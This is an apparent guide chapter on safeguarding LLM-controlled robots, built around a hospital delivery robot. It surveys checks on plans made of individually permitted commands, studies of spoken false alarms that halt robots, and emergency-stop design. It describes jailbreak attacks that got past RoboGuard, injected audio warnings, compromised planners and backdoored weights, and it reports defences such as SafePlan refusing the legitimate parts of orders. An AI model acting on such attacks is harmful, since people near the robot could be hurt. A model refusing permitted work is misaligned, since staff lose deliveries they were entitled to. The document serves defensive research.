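As an invented example, if a stranger's voice has a 0.1% chance of matching any one voiceprint and the system checks it against those of 200 staff, the chance of at least one false match is about 18%, assuming the comparisons are independent. Asking speakers to state their names first would let the system compare each voice with a single voiceprint.

Even perfect voice recognition would identify only the voice. It wouldn't show that the transcript is right, or that the nurse meant this robot and this delivery. A recording of her ordering a delivery to 103 last week might pass a voice check today, whereas AuthGuard-R would reject the reused mission. Someone who cloned her voice could also issue orders she never gave.

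The builder also has to decide which part of the robot acts on the result of the voice check. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026), which concerns false alarms that halt a robot, includes a defence prompt that instructs the LLM to act on spoken commands and safety alerts only if they match the registered operator's voice profile. Like any rule in a prompt, this one can fail, so it is safer to send the result directly to the gate.

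Speaker recognition is still reasonable for tasks such as letting a known nurse ask where the robot is going, or start a request that she then confirms on her phone. She can give the details of the delivery by voice, then authorize it with the signature.

### When the plan has to change

Suppose Station 101 really is closed. Under AuthGuard-R, the medicine waits until an authorized person signs a new version of the mission.

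Suppose 30 robots each make 50 deliveries a day and 2% of the deliveries need a new signature. The staff would receive 30 requests a day. If the robots wait five minutes for each response, the fleet loses two and a half hours a day. A five-minute wait may be acceptable for routine supplies, but not for an urgent medicine.

Tests on software agents suggest that requests for confirmation make a system much more useful. Ameur and colleagues' system compared each sensitive value in a call with the user's intent. It couldn't always trace or resolve a value, and it completed only 46.7% of harmless tasks without confirmation, compared with 93.3% with it. The tests were mainly synthetic, so the exact rates may not carry over to robots. Still, a hospital that switched on strict checks without arranging for someone to answer questions could expect many unfinished deliveries.

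A lost connection makes the delay worse, because the robot can't receive a new mission until the connection returns. It can still verify an existing signature by itself, since it needs only the mission and the public key.

The operator can avoid some requests by signing alternatives in advance. Chepuri and Srivastava allow a mission to include either of two corridors, for example. For the closed station, the mission could permit delivery to 103 if the hospital's scheduling system reports that 101 is closed. The condition should accept reports only from that system, since accepting any report of a closure would let the notice change the destination. Each alternative also gives a misled planner another permitted action, so it makes sense to sign only those that staff use regularly. For rarer problems, the mission could let the robot return the unopened package to the pharmacy.

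## When do permitted commands add up to harm?

Suppose the hospital fits its delivery robot with an arm. A nurse clearing a counter tells it to put a bottle of medicine in a cardboard box, and a colleague later tells it to throw the box away. Both commands are on the permitted list and pass the checks on speed, force and distance, so the robot carries them out and throws away the medicine.

A gate that checks each command on its own can't prevent this without also blocking useful tasks. Forbidding the robot to discard boxes would stop it from tidying up, and forbidding it to put medicine in boxes would stop it from packing a delivery. Permitted commands can combine to cause harm in several ways, and the gate needs different information to catch each one.

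| Source of the harm | Example | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The robot enters a ward and then seals the package, instead of sealing it first | A record of whether the package is sealed |
| Context | The robot unlocks its cabinet while a visitor is standing next to it | Current sensor readings |
| Accumulated effect | The robot puts an eighth 2 kg box on a shelf that can hold 15 kg | A running total |

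Context is the easiest to check, because the gate needs only fresh sensor readings. The gate could also treat the medicine example as a matter of context, though it seems to require a history of commands. If the robot's state lists what is in each box, the gate can block the command to discard this box without checking the earlier command. The difficulty is choosing which facts to record, since nobody can record everything about every object in a hospital.

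Language models are also worse at sequences than at single actions. *CAPSafe* (2026) reports that in a text-based household simulator, strong models accurately detected unsafe actions when they had detailed information about the surroundings, but had trouble planning long tasks safely. About a third of the unsafe tasks left a hazard after the robot finished. *LEASH* (2026) has a separate category for tasks that require memory of earlier steps. To pass one of these tasks, the robot must stop the harmful part in time and still complete the safe instructions.

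### A rule about a sequence

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what may happen over time. The version most relevant here, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds a few operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒).

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p is true at every step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| p U q | p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true |
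| p W q | The same, except that q may never become true |

Suppose the hospital decides that the robot must never be in a ward while carrying an unsealed package. In LTL, this is

G ¬(in_ward ∧ carrying ∧ ¬sealed)

The LLM proposes a plan in which the robot picks up the package, takes the lift, drives to Station 101 and seals the package there. Before the robot moves, a program works out what would be true after each step and tests the formula.

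| After this step | in_ward | carrying | sealed | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the pharmacy | No | No | No | Holds |
| Pick up the package | No | Yes | No | Holds |
| Take the lift | No | Yes | No | Holds |
| Go to Station 101 | Yes | Yes | No | Broken |

The program rejects the plan at the trip to Station 101. If the LLM moves the sealing step to just after the pickup, `sealed` is true when the robot reaches the ward and the plan passes. Both plans contain the same commands, so checking each command separately against a list would give the same result for both.

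Other rules need some memory. After visiting an isolation room, for example, the robot might have to stay out of all other patient rooms until somebody disinfects it:

G(in_isolation ⇒ (¬in_other_room W disinfected))

Software can convert this formula into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states. This rule needs only two working states, "clean" and "needs disinfecting". A visit to the isolation room switches the automaton to "needs disinfecting", and disinfection switches it back to "clean". The robot breaks the rule if it enters another patient room before disinfecting. The automaton uses the same amount of memory however many steps the robot takes.

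LTL suits some rules better than others. G(picked_up ⇒ F delivered) requires the robot to eventually deliver every package it picks up. A robot that has stood in a lift for an hour hasn't broken this rule, because it could still make the delivery, so the builder needs to add a deadline. LTL also has no arithmetic, so another program has to add up the weights on the shelf and supply a true-or-false value such as `overloaded`.

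As with other inputs to a gate, values such as `sealed` should come from a sensor where possible, not from the LLM.

### Rules generated for the scene

A builder can write the package rule by hand, but a general rule such as "keep exits clear" doesn't identify the doors on a particular ward. RoboGuard, a 2025 system, uses an LLM to fill in that detail.

RoboGuard has two stages. In the first, a protected LLM, called the root of trust, reasons from general safety rules and a map of the objects and regions around the robot to produce LTL rules for that scene. On the ward, "keep exits clear" might become G ¬(parked ∧ at_door_3).

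The second stage, called control synthesis, doesn't use an LLM. It compares the proposed plan with the generated rules and, if they conflict, produces a plan that obeys the rules and stays as close as possible to what the user asked for. If a delivery plan includes a wait in front of door 3, for example, it might remove the wait and keep the rest of the trip.

RoboGuard's safety theorem depends on this second stage. If φ stands for the generated rules and p* for the final plan, then

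p* ⊨ φ

which means that p* satisfies φ. A planner under an attacker's control can't change that. But p* is safe only if φ describes the dangers correctly, and the LLM wrote φ. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, point out that RoboGuard's safety therefore depends entirely on the first stage.

RoboGuard's developers tested it in simulation and on a real robot, under what they considered worst-case jailbreaks. It cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, and they report no loss of performance on safe plans.

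Other researchers have measured worse results. Taheri and colleagues took 70 harmful behaviours from the RoboGuard study and generated new attack prompts for them. Four attacks (5.7%) succeeded when RoboGuard ran on GPT-4o, and seven (10%) when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The GPT-4o count rose to seven when the attacker could read the generated rules and adjust the prompt. RoboGuard also let many harmful commands through in Obi and colleagues' earlier comparison with SafeGate. Both teams were comparing RoboGuard with a system of their own, so their results call for some caution, but the 2.5% figure clearly doesn't hold for every set of orders.

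Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to an error in the generated rules. One order would have left an oven running with its door open. The protected LLM generated

G ¬switchoff(oven)

which forbids the robot to turn the oven *off*. In another case, moving a carbon monoxide detector away from its power outlet would have disabled it. The generated rule prohibited only switching the detector off, and a further rule required the detector to end up on a closet shelf, which was the attacker's goal. The plans obeyed these rules, so the theorem held in both cases.

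A builder could catch some of these errors by testing each generated rule on a few plans with known answers. For example, a plan that ends by turning the oven off should pass, but the rule above would reject it. SafeGate avoids invented rules by using human-written templates.

### A judge with a memory

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to judge each action in a plan and keep a record of how earlier actions have changed the scene, without needing formulas. The same team also built a backdoor attack on robot planners. According to Popular Science, the team presented both pieces of work at IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

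The method has four steps:

1. Software removes every object that the plan doesn't involve from the description of the scene.
2. The judge receives the next action, the valid actions, the current scene and the actions so far, and classifies the next action as malicious or not.
3. If the action passes, another LLM call updates the scene description, and the software stores the new version.
4. The process repeats for the following action. If the judge finds an action malicious, the robot halts and the planner has to make another plan.

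After the robot puts the medicine bottle in the box, the stored description records that the bottle is inside. When the next action is to put the box in the bin, a short prompt contains both that action and the bottle's location. A judge that receives the whole plan and a full description of the building has to find the connection among many irrelevant lines.

To test this, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless household plans from a simulator called VirtualHome and inserted harmful behaviours from a set of 91 they had written by hand. In easy cases, the harmful actions came one after another. In medium cases, two to four harmless steps separated them, and in hard cases, five or more. The project page for *PROTEA* gives a total of 1,438 plans.

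In the results below, recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful. In the "whole plan" columns, the judge received the complete plan and the full scene at once.

| Model | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
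| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these three models, tracking each step caught no more harmful plans and caused many more false alarms. The models flagged a robot merely for approaching a rubbish bin or turning on a second light. Altaweel and colleagues suggest that judging one action at a time makes these models too likely to flag steps that look odd in isolation.

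The opposite happened with Llama 3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-4. When given the whole plan at once, their recall was only 79%, 53% and 51%. Removing irrelevant objects raised recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard plans, and full PROTEA also improved it substantially, even on the hard plans. All six models are now old, so a builder should test a judge both with and without the step-by-step memory.

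Precision can make false alarms look rarer than they are, because it depends on the share of plans that are harmful. If the dataset consists of the 750 harmless originals and 688 harmful versions, which seems likely, Grok flagged about 7% of the harmless plans when it judged whole plans and 39% under PROTEA. A robot with 50 jobs a day would be interrupted unnecessarily three or four times a day at the lower rate and about 20 times at the higher one. In a hospital where one plan in a thousand was harmful, even the 7% rate would produce about 67 false alarms for every harmful plan.

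Judges most often missed the loss of important items, a category that also includes the medicine in the box. Throwing away keys or a phone involves no fire, poison or broken glass, so the judge has to recognise that the object matters to somebody. Judges also missed dangers when they failed to connect objects, as when a plan put a spoon in a bowl and then put the bowl in a microwave.

Altaweel and colleagues also had a real robot carry out the harmful medicine plan, and it threw the container away. The accuracy figures, however, come from judging simulated plans.

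*PlanGuard* (2026) describes another detector that checks a complete plan before execution. It is meant to recognise dangers that arise from dependencies between subtasks. Checking the whole plan in advance has an advantage, because a judge that checks each step during the job may stop the robot with the task half done.

### Refusing part of an order

Refusing a whole order because of one bad step can also cause trouble. If a nurse asks the robot to put away towels, pack the medicine in a box and throw the box out, she still needs the towels put away. RuleGraph, which Taheri and colleagues presented in October 2026, is designed to remove the harmful part and complete the rest.

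An LLM first turns six general principles into plain-language rules for the scene, without access to the user's order. The principles cover privacy, other people's property, physical harm, hazardous conditions, careful handling and clear exits. Another LLM call divides the order into parts, and a judge considers each part in the context of the whole order. If individually harmless parts are dangerous together, RuleGraph removes the fewest parts needed to break up the combination. For the nurse's order, removing "throw the box out" would be enough.

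RuleGraph then turns the remaining parts into a goal and checks that the goal is safe. For each relevant rule, an LLM makes a separate plan to reach the goal. Ordinary code checks that the plan is physically possible, for instance that the robot's hand is empty before it grabs something. An LLM judge checks that the plan obeys the rule. The judge never receives the planner's explanation, so a persuasive argument can't influence the verdict. The planning LLM then combines the plans two at a time, with a check after each combination, until a single plan obeys all the rules.

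Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 long orders, most of which mixed legitimate actions with one attack. To handle an order correctly, a system had to complete every legitimate part and none of the harmful ones, or refuse completely if nothing legitimate remained. These are the results with GPT-4o, converted from percentages to counts:

| System | Attacks that succeeded, of 97 | Orders handled correctly, of 97 |
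|---|---|---|
| No protection | 97 | 0 |
| One plan, revised after feedback from a judge | 14 | 18 |
| RoboGuard | 9 | 16 |
| SafePlan | 5 | 19 |
| RuleGraph with one planner for all rules | 2 | 65 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 81 |

SafePlan, another recent defence, screens the order before planning and then checks the plan against conditions that an LLM generates. It often detected the attack but also refused the legitimate parts of the order.

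Most of RuleGraph's advantage comes from dividing the order and building a safe goal, as the row with one planner shows. These two steps alone give 65 correct results, compared with 18 for the simpler judge. The graph of separate plans adds another 16. A builder with limited computing power might reasonably use the two steps without the graph.

RoboGuard's 16 is surprising, because its synthesis step is supposed to keep as much of the user's plan as the rules allow. Taheri and colleagues describe RoboGuard as accepting or rejecting an order as a whole, so their version may not have fully used that step. Wrong rules could also have spoiled the legitimate parts of the plan.

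No attack succeeded against RuleGraph in these 97 orders, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. RuleGraph also stopped all 70 RoboGuard attacks, even when the attacker could observe its internal decisions. Its rules are in ordinary language and an LLM judges whether a plan obeys them, so it has no theorem like RoboGuard's. The tests used symbolic plans, in which a program already had the position and condition of every object.

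These results can't be compared directly with PROTEA's. Altaweel and colleagues assumed a compromised planner that adds harmful steps to a harmless request, whereas most of Taheri and colleagues' orders contain the attack themselves. Also, PROTEA can check plans from an existing planner, while RuleGraph does the planning itself.

### When a safe plan stops being safe

Suppose the plan has passed every check and the robot leaves the pharmacy with a sealed package. In the lift, someone opens the package to look for a label. The plan hasn't changed, but its next step would now take an unsealed package into the ward.

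To catch this, a program has to test the rules while the robot is working. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for ROS 2 actions, such as the trip to a station. An action looks like a single job to the developer, but ROS 2 implements it with two topics and three services. The monitor matches their messages by each goal's identification number, so it can track which goals are still running.

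Their example is a simulated robot with a wheeled base and an arm. One program handles navigation and another plans the arm's movements. Neither has the full picture, so each can approve a request that conflicts with what the other is doing. The monitor enforces three rules:

- G(nav_request ⇒ (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry)): the robot may start a trip only with its arm in one of two compact positions.
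- G(arm_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active): it may not start a new arm movement during a trip.
- G(gripper_open_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active): it may not start opening its gripper during a trip.

In one test, the robot had to carry a box five metres. After two metres, it received a request to open the gripper. Without the monitor, it dropped the box; with the monitor, it refused the request and kept driving. A second test with an arm movement had a similar result. Both trips began with the arm in a permitted position, so Paltrinieri and Ferrando didn't test whether the monitor blocks a trip that begins with the arm extended.

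The monitor's correct response depends on how far the action has progressed. If a goal hasn't reached the program that will carry it out, the monitor can return a refusal. Once that program has accepted the goal, the monitor has to send a cancellation. Blocking the progress messages would hide the robot's movement without stopping it.

As written, the three rules seem to leave a gap. Suppose the robot is standing still and accepts an order to extend its arm, then receives an order to drive before the arm has noticeably moved. Both requests pass, because no trip was active at the first and the arm was still compact at the second. The arm then extends while the robot drives. The builder could close the gap by also requiring that no arm movement is in progress when a trip starts.

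Paltrinieri and Ferrando mention a related limit. An action may satisfy the rules when it starts but break them later or when it reaches its goal, and predicting this would require information about how the surroundings may change. They also give the example of a robot that has finished a grasp but is still holding a fixed handle. Driving away could then be dangerous even though no arm action is running.

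To handle the opened package, the hospital would need a sensor on the seal and a rule that cancels the trip when the seal breaks. It would also have to decide what the robot does next. If the seal breaks inside the ward, stopping would leave the open package where it shouldn't be, so taking it back to the lift may be better.

### What the checks cost

These methods need very different amounts of information and computing power. The last column covers harmless orders or plans that a method blocked or delayed.

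| Method | What it needs to know | Computing cost | Harmless tasks held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written LTL rules | The rules, and a reliable value for each fact in them | Small, with no LLM | Depends on the rules |
| RoboGuard | General rules and a map of the scene | One LLM call to write the rules, then ordinary code | No loss according to its developers; 21 of 83 in Obi and colleagues' test |
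| PROTEA | The plan and the condition of each object in it | About 22 to 26 LLM calls and 25 to 204 seconds per plan | Roughly 20 to 39% with the three models in the table above (estimate) |
| RuleGraph | The scene, the robot's skills and six principles | About 10 LLM calls for three rules, plus the earlier stages and any retries | 0 of 40 |
| ROS 2 action monitor | Live messages, including the arm's position | Typically 5 to 17 ms per action in a benchmark | Not measured |

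RuleGraph needs more computation as the number of rules grows. With n rules, combining plans in pairs takes up to 2n − 1 planning stages, and each stage needs at least one call to make the plan and another to judge it. Twenty rules could therefore require 78 calls, although RuleGraph saves some work when several stages produce the same plan. Each stage may also go through up to seven rounds. RuleGraph wrongly refused none of 40 harmless orders, which is encouraging, but the true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as about 7%.

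The ROS 2 monitor's delay is tiny compared with a two-minute trip, but it adds up over many short actions. In Paltrinieri and Ferrando's largest benchmark, 400 very short actions took 8.8 seconds with the monitor and 0.9 without it. The rule checker in that benchmark approved everything, so checking real rules would take longer. Each progress message must also wait for a check, and a long navigation action may send many.

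Hand-written rules make sense for the few sequences that the hospital already knows are dangerous, such as taking an unsealed package into a ward. A program on the delivery robot can check the plan against these rules, then check again during the trip. An LLM judge's false alarms would hold up safe deliveries if it checked every one, so the hospital could use it only for plans that include something hard to undo, such as throwing an object away. The judge would check the whole plan before the robot picks anything up.

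## Should the stop command pass through the language model?

If a visitor's sleeve catches on the delivery robot's cabinet and she shouts for it to stop, the robot should stop at once, even though she has no authority to give it other orders and no time to sign anything. But if the robot stops for every shout, anyone can keep it standing in the corridor all day without touching it.

The checks described so far don't resolve this conflict. Chepuri and Srivastava list false warnings among the ways to interfere with a mission, and their proofs don't cover attacks that only keep the robot from working. Their authorization gate can block a trip to the wrong station, but if the planner keeps proposing to wait, the gate can't make it continue the trip to the right one.

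If the stop command goes through the LLM, the LLM can fail to act on a real alarm or act on a false one. A robot at full speed could also drag the visitor a couple of metres in the time the LLM takes to respond.

### How models respond to false alarms

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (April 2026) measured how often models act on false alarms. The tests used a simulated household robot and four vision-language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. At each decision point, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, the current task, the conversation so far and a transcript of the robot's audio. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person.

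The researchers inserted short safety warnings into the transcript, all in ordinary language that a frightened person might use. They tried 15 warnings, seven system prompts (one with no defence and six with different defences) and three ways of routing the operator's orders. These are the shares of trials in which the model stopped:

| How the operator's orders arrived | Gemini | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
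|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same audio transcript as other speech | 8.1% | 6.7% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| In the audio transcript, with each speaker labelled as verified or unknown | 10.4% | 6.5% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| In a separate text channel | 3.9% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

These rates are low because they pool weak warnings with strong ones and defended prompts with the undefended one. The differences between rows are more useful than the rates themselves. Labelling the stranger as unknown clearly helped only InternVL, but a separate text channel for the operator reduced false stops in every model. The study suggests that the models give text marked as audio as much authority as a sensor reading. That doesn't explain the last row very well, since the false alarm was marked as audio there too. Perhaps the operator's order is easier to distinguish when it arrives through a separate channel.

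The peak rates are far higher. This table covers only the six most effective warnings:

| Warnings inserted | Gemini | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| Two identical | 75.0% | 69.4% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
| Two different | 77.5% | 96.7% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| Three identical | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

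In all four models, different warnings produced more stops than repetitions of the same warning. According to the study's introduction, two different warnings are two to four times as effective as a repeated one, but in this table the ratio ranges from about one for Gemini to two for Qwen.

The proposed explanation is that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. This is sensible when a smoke detector and a heat sensor both raise an alarm, but two lines in a transcript may come from one loudspeaker, and the models can't tell this from the text. When the models explained why they had stopped, they mentioned at least two kinds of signal in 63% of explanations after two different warnings, compared with 46% after a repeated warning.

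Another possible explanation is that a more varied set of warnings is more likely to include one the model is sensitive to. To test this, the researchers compared two warnings of the same kind with two of different kinds. The mixture produced slightly more stops (31.3% against 28.0%), and the gap widened with three warnings (45.3% against 37.6%). This supports their explanation, but the differences are too small to rule out the other one.

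Models could sometimes check a warning against the picture. In the pooled results, warnings about visible hazards caused a stop in only about 2 to 3% of trials, while a warning about a fault inside the robot caused one in 10.9%. However, a warning about another invisible hazard caused a stop in only 3.8%, so visibility doesn't fully explain the difference.

The models didn't become less likely to stop as false alarms repeated during a conversation either. Over four turns without a defensive prompt, stop rates on the turns with a warning ranged from 24.2% for GPT-5 Nano to 87.0% for Qwen. The study reports a 28.2% stop rate for Qwen at single decision points. Four turns are too few to show how a robot would behave after a morning of false alarms.

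Excessive caution from learning to refuse requests in safety training doesn't seem to explain how often the models stop. The researchers tested a version of Qwen from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse, and it stopped in 14.5% of trials, against 13.8% for the ordinary version.

### What defensive prompts did

The six defensive prompts told the model to treat warnings more sceptically. The next table averages the four models' results for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" includes stops, needless alerts to a person, and responses in which the robot acknowledged the warning without continuing its task.

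| Instruction in the prompt | Stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 58% | 70% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 31% | 50% |
| Continue cautiously and ask the operator | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore all warnings from the audio | 12% | 41% |
| Require three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

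The instruction to ignore audio reduced stops much more than it reduced disruption as a whole. With it, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of taking the next step of its task. A robot that keeps announcing that it will ignore an alarm is little more useful to a nurse waiting for medicine than one that has stopped.

Qwen's figures need some caution, because it often behaved this way without any false alarm. Under the instruction to ignore audio, its total disruption was 98%, but subtracting those cases leaves 31.5 percentage points. The averages in the last column therefore include some idleness that no attacker caused. Gemini had 5% disruption with the same prompt.

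Some defences made a model worse. The voice rule raised Qwen's stop rate from 84% to 94%, and the camera rule raised InternVL's from 45% to 71%. A model that receives only a transcript can't really follow the voice rule, because it has no voice to compare with the operator's.

More seriously, when instructed to ignore audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5 Nano responded to only 0.6%. A robot with this instruction would almost certainly not help the visitor with the trapped sleeve. The study concludes that every tested defence that reduced false stops also weakened the response to real hazards, although its clearest figures are for this prompt. The rule that requires three warnings could also miss real hazards, since a person in danger may shout only once.

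No robot moved in these tests, and the researchers put the words directly into the transcript instead of playing them aloud. The rates therefore don't include warnings that a microphone would miss or garble in a noisy ward. Newer or larger models may judge the pictures better. But if a real warning and a false one have identical transcripts and the camera images don't show which is real, a better model would have no other information to tell them apart.

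*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* points out that anyone close enough to play a false alarm could usually unplug the robot or block its path instead, which limits the added threat. However, a spoken false alarm is harder to trace than an object left in the robot's way, and one loudspeaker could affect every robot that passes.

### A stop that no model can override

The usual engineering answer is to keep the stop away from the LLM. The robot has a button wired to a circuit that stops the motors, and a small independent program that can also stop them when a bumper, force sensor or laser scanner detects danger. The rule for movement is then roughly

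move = gate_allows AND NOT button AND NOT sensor_stop AND NOT fault

The LLM affects only the first term. It can propose a stop but can't cancel one that came from anywhere else. ROSClaw includes an emergency stop that halts the robot whatever the LLM proposes, though Cardenas and colleagues say the limits enforced by their software are not formal safety certificates. Chepuri and Srivastava also put the emergency controller outside the LLM, in the small part of their design that has to be trustworthy.

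This arrangement removes the risk that a model will fail to act on the button. A stranger can still cause a false stop by pressing it, but they have to stand next to the robot, where staff can see them.

Spoken warnings are harder to handle because some describe dangers that no sensor will confirm. The robot's laser scanner, for example, may not distinguish a trapped sleeve from a person standing nearby. So it makes sense for the robot to pause briefly after any shouted warning, using a simple speech detector that works without the LLM. It can then check its bumper, force and distance sensors. If they confirm a hazard, the robot stays stopped; otherwise it can continue slowly while somebody at a control desk looks at the camera image.

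The harm a false alarm can do depends largely on how long the robot pauses. If someone plays one every minute and the robot pauses for ten seconds each time, it loses a sixth of its working time, and a two-minute trip takes about 24 seconds longer (more if it also slows down). If each alarm required a five-minute wait for staff, the robot would stand still for most of the day. After several unconfirmed alarms, it could ask staff to investigate the source, but only once. According to the study, people who receive many false alerts learn to ignore them.

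The study recommends checking voices before the text reaches the LLM, along with hardware interlocks and separate safety classifiers, but tested none of these. Voice checks are a poor way to decide who may stop a robot, because a visitor's voice won't be on file, but they are more useful for deciding who may restart it. A good rule would be to let anyone stop the robot by pressing a button and only authenticated staff restart it.

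### When stopping causes harm

Cutting the power is a reasonable emergency stop for a wheeled delivery robot whose brakes close when the power fails. It can be dangerous for other robots. Machine builders distinguish three kinds of stop, which the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 calls categories 0, 1 and 2:

| Kind of stop | Arm holding a heavy box | Balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power immediately (0) | May drop the box unless brakes and gripper hold it | Falls over |
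| Stop under control, then cut the power (1) | Can put the box down first | Can sit or kneel first |
| Stop under control and keep the power on (2) | Keeps holding the box | Keeps balancing, with live motors |

A stop that keeps the power on depends on software, which may be faulty. If a humanoid's balance controller has failed, there may be no safe way to stop the robot, and the only protection is to keep people out of the area where it could fall. A robot arm can also be dangerous even when it stops correctly, for instance if it stays in place while pressing somebody's hand against a table.

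The builder needs a short list of safe actions that remain available whatever the LLM outputs or the gate permits: slow down, hold a load, lower it, sit down, or release pressure. Ordinary code should choose among them based on the robot's state and sensor readings. It shouldn't lower a box if a foot is underneath, or make a humanoid kneel beside a patient's bed if there isn't enough room. The same code can choose an action when the network connection drops.

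These actions still need low limits on speed and force, because a false alarm can trigger them too. An attacker gains little by making the robot put its box down, but if the emergency action were a fast move to the nearest wall, a false alarm could injure someone.

### What the law and the standards require

In Europe, the main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Several of its requirements would be difficult to meet if the LLM were the only way to stop the robot:

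| Requirement | Difficulty for an LLM |
|---|---|
| The emergency stop has a clearly visible control that people can reach quickly | A microphone and a model don't provide one |
| It works at all times, in every operating mode | The model may be busy or on a server that the robot can't reach |
| It stops the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks | A turn can take seconds |
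| The stop lasts until someone releases it, and releasing it doesn't restart the machine | The LLM may propose moving again |
| Control systems withstand foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard | False warnings change what the model does |

The European Union allows the emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, which could include a humanoid sitting down. It also requires that the machine not drop anything it is holding, and that a machine stopped with its power on be monitored. The emergency stop must back up other protections, so a builder can't use it as a reason to leave out obstacle detection.

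The Regulation's general section on stopping doesn't apply to driving, which has its own rules. A self-propelled machine must be able to slow down, brake and stay put safely. If it is autonomous, it must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles that could be at risk, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. A hospital can't fence off its corridors, so the delivery robot would need to detect people and obstacles. Its control system must also perform these safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor is giving orders.

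That supervisor has to work with something close to a permitted-command list. The remote controls may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area.

The Regulation allows machine learning in safety functions but requires a stricter assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It isn't clear whether this includes an LLM whose weights stay fixed after the robot is sold. For self-evolving control systems designed to work with some autonomy, the manufacturer must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The system must also be able to record its software's safety decisions and keep those records for a year.

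The rules for AI in machinery are still changing. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the machinery rules. According to EUROGIP, the European Commission must add them by 2 August 2028. The requirements must cover subjects including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and reporting of serious incidents, according to a summary from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the EU's AI Act to help show that they comply.

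The Omnibus also explains that an AI system has a safety function under the AI Act only if its manufacturer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Providing convenience or automation isn't enough. An LLM that only plans deliveries would therefore not count merely because it is part of a robot. If the manufacturer also intended it to recognise emergencies and stop the motors, it probably would. This gives builders a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep emergency stopping separate from planning.

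ISO 10218, revised in 2025, includes stopping requirements for industrial robots, and ISO 13482 includes them for personal care robots. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* notes that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 doesn't address attacks that work through the meaning of words. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires them to take priority over the machine's other functions.

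CEN's *EN ISO 13849-1:2023* (2023) covers the reliability of such a function. It is the European edition of a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, which it grades from a to e. ISO 13850 requires at least level c for an emergency stop. Level c corresponds to fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation.

If the robot received one genuine stop call every hour, this would mean, roughly, that the LLM could miss no more than about three in a million. To be 95% confident of that, a builder would need about a million test calls without a miss. At two seconds each, one copy of the model could process them in 23 days. It would be harder to collect a million realistic emergencies, with different voices, rooms and background noise, and to repeat the test after every model update. Even then, passing would be weak evidence that the LLM could withstand an attacker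 who looks for its rare failures. A button and a relay have far fewer ways to fail, and engineers can examine each one.

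## What happens when the network, the central service or the model has been tampered with?

A command gate protects the robot only from commands that pass through it. ROSClaw's gate checks each call from the LLM before the plugin publishes a velocity to `/cmd_vel`. But a ROS 2 topic can have several publishers, so if another program on the network publishes to `/cmd_vel`, the controller receives those messages without the gate checking them. The robot could then drive as fast as its motors allow, with nothing unusual in the gate's log.

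An attacker has at least five routes to the motors:

| Route | Example on the delivery robot | What a gate on the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Another program commands the motors directly | Somebody on the hospital's Wi-Fi publishes velocities | Nothing |
| False sensor messages | A fake laser reading shows an empty corridor | Apply its rules, but to the wrong facts |
| A compromised speech or planning service | The server changes every destination to Station 103 | Refuse whatever the list or the signed mission doesn't allow |
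| A malicious update | New software arrives with a looser list | Nothing, if the update replaces the gate |
| Altered model weights | The planner works normally until a certain phrase appears | The same as for a compromised planning service |

These routes can also combine. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide such a robot into four layers: the physical parts, the operating system and middleware, the algorithms, and the cloud services. They observe that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. Somebody who breaks into the maker's update server could, without attacking the language model, install a program that moves the wheels.

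### What ROS 2 security stops

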